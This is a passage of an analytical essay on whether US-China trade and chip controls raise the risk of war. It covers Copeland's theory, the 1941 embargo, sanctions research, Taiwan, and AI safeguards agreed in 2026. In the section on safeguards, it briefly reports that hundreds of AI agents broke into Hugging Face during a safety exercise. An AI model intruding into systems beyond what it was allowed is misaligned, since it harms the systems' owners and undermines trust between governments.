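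A sudden shift would be more dangerous than this gradual one. The MATCH Act, the bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, could quickly reduce what Chinese factories can make. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits would be "a pretty big red line for China". William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects both sides to retaliate more once the new Congress meets in January, and China to restrict rare earths again. The truce expires that month, five days after the public comment period on the 20% tariff ends.

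## Whether economic pressure raises the risk of war

Since 2018 the United States and China have escalated their disputes over tariffs, chips and minerals only by economic means. Scholars disagree about whether economic pressure makes military escalation more likely. A country that expects to lose vital supplies may fight while it still has them, but being able to weaken a rival with sanctions gives a country less reason to attack it.

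### Trade expectations

Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt trade. Realists reply that dependence makes a country vulnerable, so it may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile the two views. He argued that a dependent country has good reason to keep the peace if its leaders expect trade to continue, but more reason to start a crisis if they expect to lose supplies or markets.

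A simple version of the comparison is:

value of peace = p × G − (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that trade continues, G is the gain from trade, and L is the harm from losing it once the economy relies on it. A government fights if it expects war to be worth more than trade.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 if trade continues (G) and loses 20 if it is cut off (L), and that its government expects a war to leave it 2 worse off. If the government sees a 90% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 7, which is better than war. If the chance falls to 50%, peace is worth −5, which is worse than war. A country with a fifth as much at stake in trade, facing the same 50% odds and the same loss from war, would value peace at −1 and would not fight. Fear of a cut-off is therefore most dangerous in a country that depends heavily on trade.

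Hu (2021), then a doctoral student at Peking University, notes in a review that the theory assumes governments mainly want security, rather than welfare or honour. It therefore explains less about a government that would fight for territory or national prestige. Expectations can also result from a government's own plans. A government that intends to invade its neighbour has good reason to expect an embargo, so the plan causes both the pessimism and the war.

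### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known case for Copeland's theory. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan could no longer pay for American oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar measures. Japan had stored enough oil for roughly two years, or less if it went to war. In early September its leaders agreed to prepare for war by late October if diplomacy failed. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and began the campaign that captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

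Historians have raised several objections to blaming the war mainly on the embargo, although the sequence of events fits the theory. Japan's leaders had approved an advance into South-East Asia on 2 July, before the freeze, and had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. They could also have regained their oil by withdrawing from China and Indochina, which the army refused to do. The United States had also begun a huge naval building programme in 1940. Japanese planners expected their navy to shrink from about 70% of the American navy's size in 1941 to about 30% in 1944, which gave them a reason to fight early even if they had plenty of oil.

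Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all the oil. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued that he had planned to license some sales, but that officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department never released the money Japan needed to pay for them. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt wanted a hard line, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson and Utley are right, those officials turned limited pressure into a complete cut-off, and Japan had no way to know that Roosevelt had not intended it.

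The embargo probably affected when Japan went to war more than its willingness to fight. It gave a government already considering war a reason not to wait. China's position today differs in most of the ways that made waiting so damaging for Japan.

| | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Most of its oil | The best AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| Effect of waiting | Stocks fell every day | Existing chips and machines keep working |
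| What conquest could provide | Oilfields | Chip factories that need foreign parts and servicing |
| Economic means of retaliation | Few | Export controls on rare earths and other minerals |
| Existing war | In China since 1937 | None |
| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Both sides |

The comparison would be closer if the United States tried to cut off China's oil imports, which supply more than two-thirds of its crude. But American planners usually discuss this as a step to take during a war over Taiwan, and nobody has proposed it as a response to Chinese chipmaking.

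Copeland's theory still implies that Beijing's response to chip controls should depend on what it expects to lose next as well as on what it has already lost. An Independent Institute review of his later book describes how this can become a spiral. If one government starts to look less rational, or more interested in glory than in security, the other expects less trade and hardens its own policy, which makes relations worse. The restrictions that followed the Geneva and Madrid talks in 2025 could have this effect even though each was limited.

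### Sanctions as an alternative to preventive war

Copeland's theory concerns the country that fears being cut off. The country imposing the cutoff may also have a reason to fight if its rival is rising fast enough to meet Powell's condition. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) adds that the declining country can use sanctions to slow its rival's rise, making a preventive war unnecessary.

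Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* describes a formal model of two rival countries, in which sanctions reduce consumption in both and shift military power towards the one that imposes them. The countries then either accept a division of the benefits or fight. Sanctions that are too weak do not alter the existing shift in power. Sanctions that are too severe may push the target into a rapid military build-up or an attack before the sanctions take effect. In the model, moderate sanctions greatly reduce the chance of war.

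In the invented example for Powell's condition, the United States fought because China's chance of winning was about to rise by 30 percentage points in a year, above the threshold of 25. If sanctions spread that rise over two years, each year's shift would be 15 points and the two countries could keep bargaining. But sanctions harsh enough to cut China's chance of winning by 30 points within a year would make China the declining side and give it a reason to attack first.

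One historical case is the American-led restriction of arms and spare parts to Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's forces had relied on Western equipment and had to use poor replacements. Only 12 of Iran's original 500 helicopters still worked when the war ended, according to Peace Science Digest, and it had received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. The case shows that denying arms can weaken an army, but it provides less evidence on whether denial prevents war, because Iran was already at war with Iraq and could not have escaped the sanctions by attacking the United States.

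The chip controls of October 2022 resemble the sanctions in the model because they cost American companies sales and were meant to preserve a lead. They also look moderate by the model's standard, since Chinese developers can still buy some foreign chips, rent others and use a growing number of domestic ones. But there is no public sign that Washington would have considered war in 2022 without export controls, so there is little support for the claim that they prevented one. The warning about severity is more useful, although the model gives no way to tell in advance when a restriction would become too harsh.

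### Do sanctions lead to military disputes?

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that a country was significantly more likely to use military force after sanctions, and that democracies were especially likely to become involved in a military dispute after imposing them. They explain this through signalling. Sanctions that hurt the country imposing them show that it cares about the dispute. Democratic leaders are under pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own voters nothing, so their signal is weak. They then find it embarrassing to back down because they have taken a public position.

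The April 2025 tariffs do not fit that explanation well, because they were expensive for American importers. Chip controls fit it better in one respect, since Nvidia's shareholders notice them but most voters never do.

Sanctions may also come before military disputes without causing them. If governments are more willing to sanction their rivals, as Drezner argued in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), hostile pairs of countries will have more sanctions and more military disputes even if the sanctions don't cause the disputes. Statistical tests on data from 1945 to 2001 that allow for influence in both directions suggest that this is only part of the answer. In those tests, sanctions and military conflict each made the other more likely.

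Zeng finds in *Tools of the Weak?* that sanctions raise the risk of escalation in a crisis only if the two countries already see each other as highly threatening, and that the effect grows with the economic damage. Leaders who perceive a serious threat tend to choose harsher and less flexible sanctions, which show the other side how hostile they are. Many officials in Washington and Beijing do see the other country as a serious threat, so this finding is not entirely reassuring. But the measures the two governments suspended at Busan are flexible, and both have been careful to keep them that way.

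These studies are of limited use for predicting a war between the United States and China. "Militarized disputes" in such data can be as minor as a threat or a show of force, and few become wars. Most sanctions also target much weaker countries without nuclear weapons. China's actions since 2022 are more direct evidence.

| Event | China's main response |
|---|---|
| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Large military drills around Taiwan and a suspended military hotline |
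| October 2022: US chip controls | Export licences for two metals, nine months later |
| April 2025: US tariffs | Tariffs, blacklists and rare-earth licences |
| December 2025: US announces an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan | Its largest drills around Taiwan up to that time |
| November 2026: US rule on remote access to AI chips | A protest and a threat of countermeasures |

China answered economic measures with economic ones and kept military pressure for disputes about Taiwan. Its navy hosted American officers in Shanghai for three days of safety talks that began two days after the remote-access rule appeared, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Five events are too few to establish a rule. In the clearest case of overlap between the two kinds of dispute, China used economic pressure in a dispute about Taiwan, restricting exports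 to Japan in January 2026 because of a remark about the island.

### Does chip denial make Taiwan less safe?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is also the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. Some critics of the export controls argue that they have reduced what China would lose from a blockade of Taiwan, but not what the United States would lose. When Huawei and other Chinese companies could order their best chips from TSMC, a blockade would have cut off their own supply. The United States has now cut off much of that supply, while Nvidia, Apple and AMD still rely on TSMC. If the critics are right, this would increase China's bargaining power under Kranz's formula, which bases it on the difference between the two sides' losses.

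Research on Ukraine gives the argument some support. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) combines a model of trade with one of diplomacy and war. It estimates that Ukraine's shift away from trade with Russia after 2014 reduced the economic damage a war would do to Ukraine but made conflict more likely, because two countries that trade less have less to lose by fighting. The estimate comes from a model fitted to a war that had already happened, so it does not show that trade would have restrained President Putin.

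The main reply is that AI chips would account for only a small part of China's losses from a blockade of Taiwan. The controls do not stop Chinese factories from buying many other chips made in Taiwan, including those used in phones and cars. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would reduce China's output by 8.9% in the first year, compared with 3.3% for the United States. Most of China's loss would come from disrupted trade and finance, and would remain even if China made every AI chip it needed.

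A less convincing version of the criticism is that denial makes Taiwan more valuable to capture, because a country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to take the factories that make them. TSMC's plants need machines and servicing from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, and American equipment and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories "not operable", and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines there remotely. China could therefore capture Taiwan and still not get the chips, whereas Japan did get oil by seizing the Dutch East Indies.

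Beijing might, however, gain from stopping TSMC's production without capturing its factories. American AI companies now depend on those factories more than Chinese ones do, so a long shutdown would narrow the American lead. The harm to China would be enormous, but the incentive grows as the controls become more effective. The United States is reducing that incentive by moving production home. The historian Messingschlager (2026) reports in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* that the agreement it signed with Taiwan in January 2026 includes $250 billion of Taiwanese investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees. He thinks the agreement could strengthen deterrence by giving more Americans a stake in Taiwan's security, or weaken it if Beijing concludes that Washington sees Taiwan as a matter of tariffs and investment.

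China's claim to Taiwan also long predates the chip industry. The Communist Party has wanted to take the island since 1949, and Chinese leaders treat the question as one of sovereignty. Hu's point about the assumptions behind Copeland's theory applies here because a government that wants territory for its own sake will not be guided mainly by trade. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the remote-access rule, Xi told him to do the "right thing" on Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, chips and Taiwan were separate subjects.

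Denying China chips has therefore probably slightly reduced what it would lose by blockading Taiwan and barely changed what it would gain by capturing the island. China's odds of military success and the politics of Taiwan's status very likely matter far more to Beijing's decision on whether to use force.

### War games and studies of sanctions in a Taiwan crisis

The most detailed public study of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan is *Lights Out?*, for which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 26 war games for CSIS in 2025. They found that electricity was Taiwan's weakest point, because its stocks of imported natural gas would last only about ten days. American and Taiwanese convoys could often break the blockade, but they lost many ships and aircraft. They concluded that a blockade would be risky for China because it could easily grow into a larger war.

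Messingschlager draws a more worrying lesson from the same games. A blockade forces Taiwan and its partners to decide whether to escalate, and China could present a milder version as customs enforcement. If Beijing thinks Washington will bargain over tariffs and investment, it might use a blockade to start a negotiation. Both conclusions can be true, because China could misjudge whether a blockade would stay limited. The games don't show whether chip controls make a blockade more likely, because they began with one already under way.

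Researchers have studied whether the threat of sanctions could deter China from attacking. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2023 that full G7 sanctions on China's biggest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at risk. Much of the damage would fall on the countries imposing the sanctions, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat. In *Sunk Costs*, a 2023 study for CSIS, Gerard DiPippo and Jude Blanchette argued that sanctions might add little to deterrence anyway, because Chinese leaders who chose war would already have accepted severe economic damage from the fighting itself.

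A 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, reached a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. According to Messingschlager's summary, it found that economic measures prepared before a crisis can influence Chinese expectations if they are credible, coordinated among allies and able to survive retaliation. China's mineral controls make retaliation harder to survive, because cutting off mineral supplies would also slow the replacement of missiles and other weapons that use rare-earth magnets.

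Denying China AI chips now also leaves the United States with less to threaten later. To deter an attack on Taiwan, it would have to threaten to cut off something else, such as spare parts for chipmaking machines or access to dollar payments. Defenders of the controls can reply that the chips would make China's forces more dangerous, and that keeping a military edge may deter an attack better than an economic threat would. Their argument is stronger if AI turns out to matter a great deal in war.

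### If leadership in AI is decisive

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology (both quoted in Erica Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Politicians often talk this way about new technology, but Chinese leaders would see chip denial very differently if they took the idea literally.

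A country far ahead in AI might find its rival's missile submarines, disable its command networks or design weapons that the rival could not match. The rival could then no longer rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Losing access to chips would therefore threaten the rival's survival as well as its income, and it would find it hard to believe a promise from the leading country not to exploit the advantage. In Powell's model, preventive war is most likely when a shift in power is large and rapid, as this one would be.

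In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a government that sees a rival close to dominance in AI to sabotage the rival's projects, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme with physical attacks on data centres. They think the fear of sabotage could restrain both sides, much as nuclear weapons do. The comparison is imperfect, because a government can see a missile launch but may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to an important advance.

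The counterargument is that nobody has seen China react this way. It responded to the most sweeping chip controls with industrial policy and licence requirements for mineral exports. It has also limited its own companies' purchases of the H200, which is hard to explain if its leaders believed that falling behind in AI for a year or two would be fatal. They may also think they can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

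This evidence comes from a period when neither country had an AI system that could decide a war, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave if it thought such a system was near. It may also omit covert sabotage that never became public. The danger would be greatest if Chinese leaders believed that the American lead was about to become permanent and that force could still prevent it. TSMC's factories would then become a more tempting target, because they are close to China and supply most of the American AI industry's chips.

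Some American officials seem aware of the problem. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not seeking "the strangulation of China" or regime change (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). He thought the Chinese understood this. His statement is useful as an assurance, but it is hard to reconcile with what Trump told reporters in September, which was that the United States was at least a year ahead in AI and would "keep it that way", according to CBS News.

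### The safeguards of 2026

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and continue a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

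The channel is meant for accidents that could look like attacks. In 2026 almost 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these broke into the computers of a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might not know whether the US government had sent them. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. The White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents count or what information the governments will share.

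Lonergan compares the arrangement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. The arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement, and it does not limit what either country may build. It can still help, because a government that receives a quick and honest warning may avoid retaliating for an accident if it trusts the warning.

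Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's state news agency said only that AI should remain under human control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports more precise proposals that experts from the two countries made before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wanted only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals.

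The other safeguard is a memorandum on military crisis communication. China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that the two armed forces had agreed to sign one soon, but the White House left it out of its list of results. No signing had been reported by early December. The *South China Morning Post* cites sources who say that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover.

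Military contacts have nevertheless increased. Officials from the two defence ministries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and the regional commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan have met for the first time in two years. Kommersant reports that experts consider the existing arrangements adequate for handling collisions at sea or in the air, but too limited for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

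Neither safeguard covers economic measures, so the United States can issue a chip control and China can stop a shipment of minerals without warning the other, although surprise made the disputes of 2025 worse. The two governments also have not agreed on how to keep talking during a blockade. Beijing suspended the military hotline after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and the two countries did not agree to restore it until November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.
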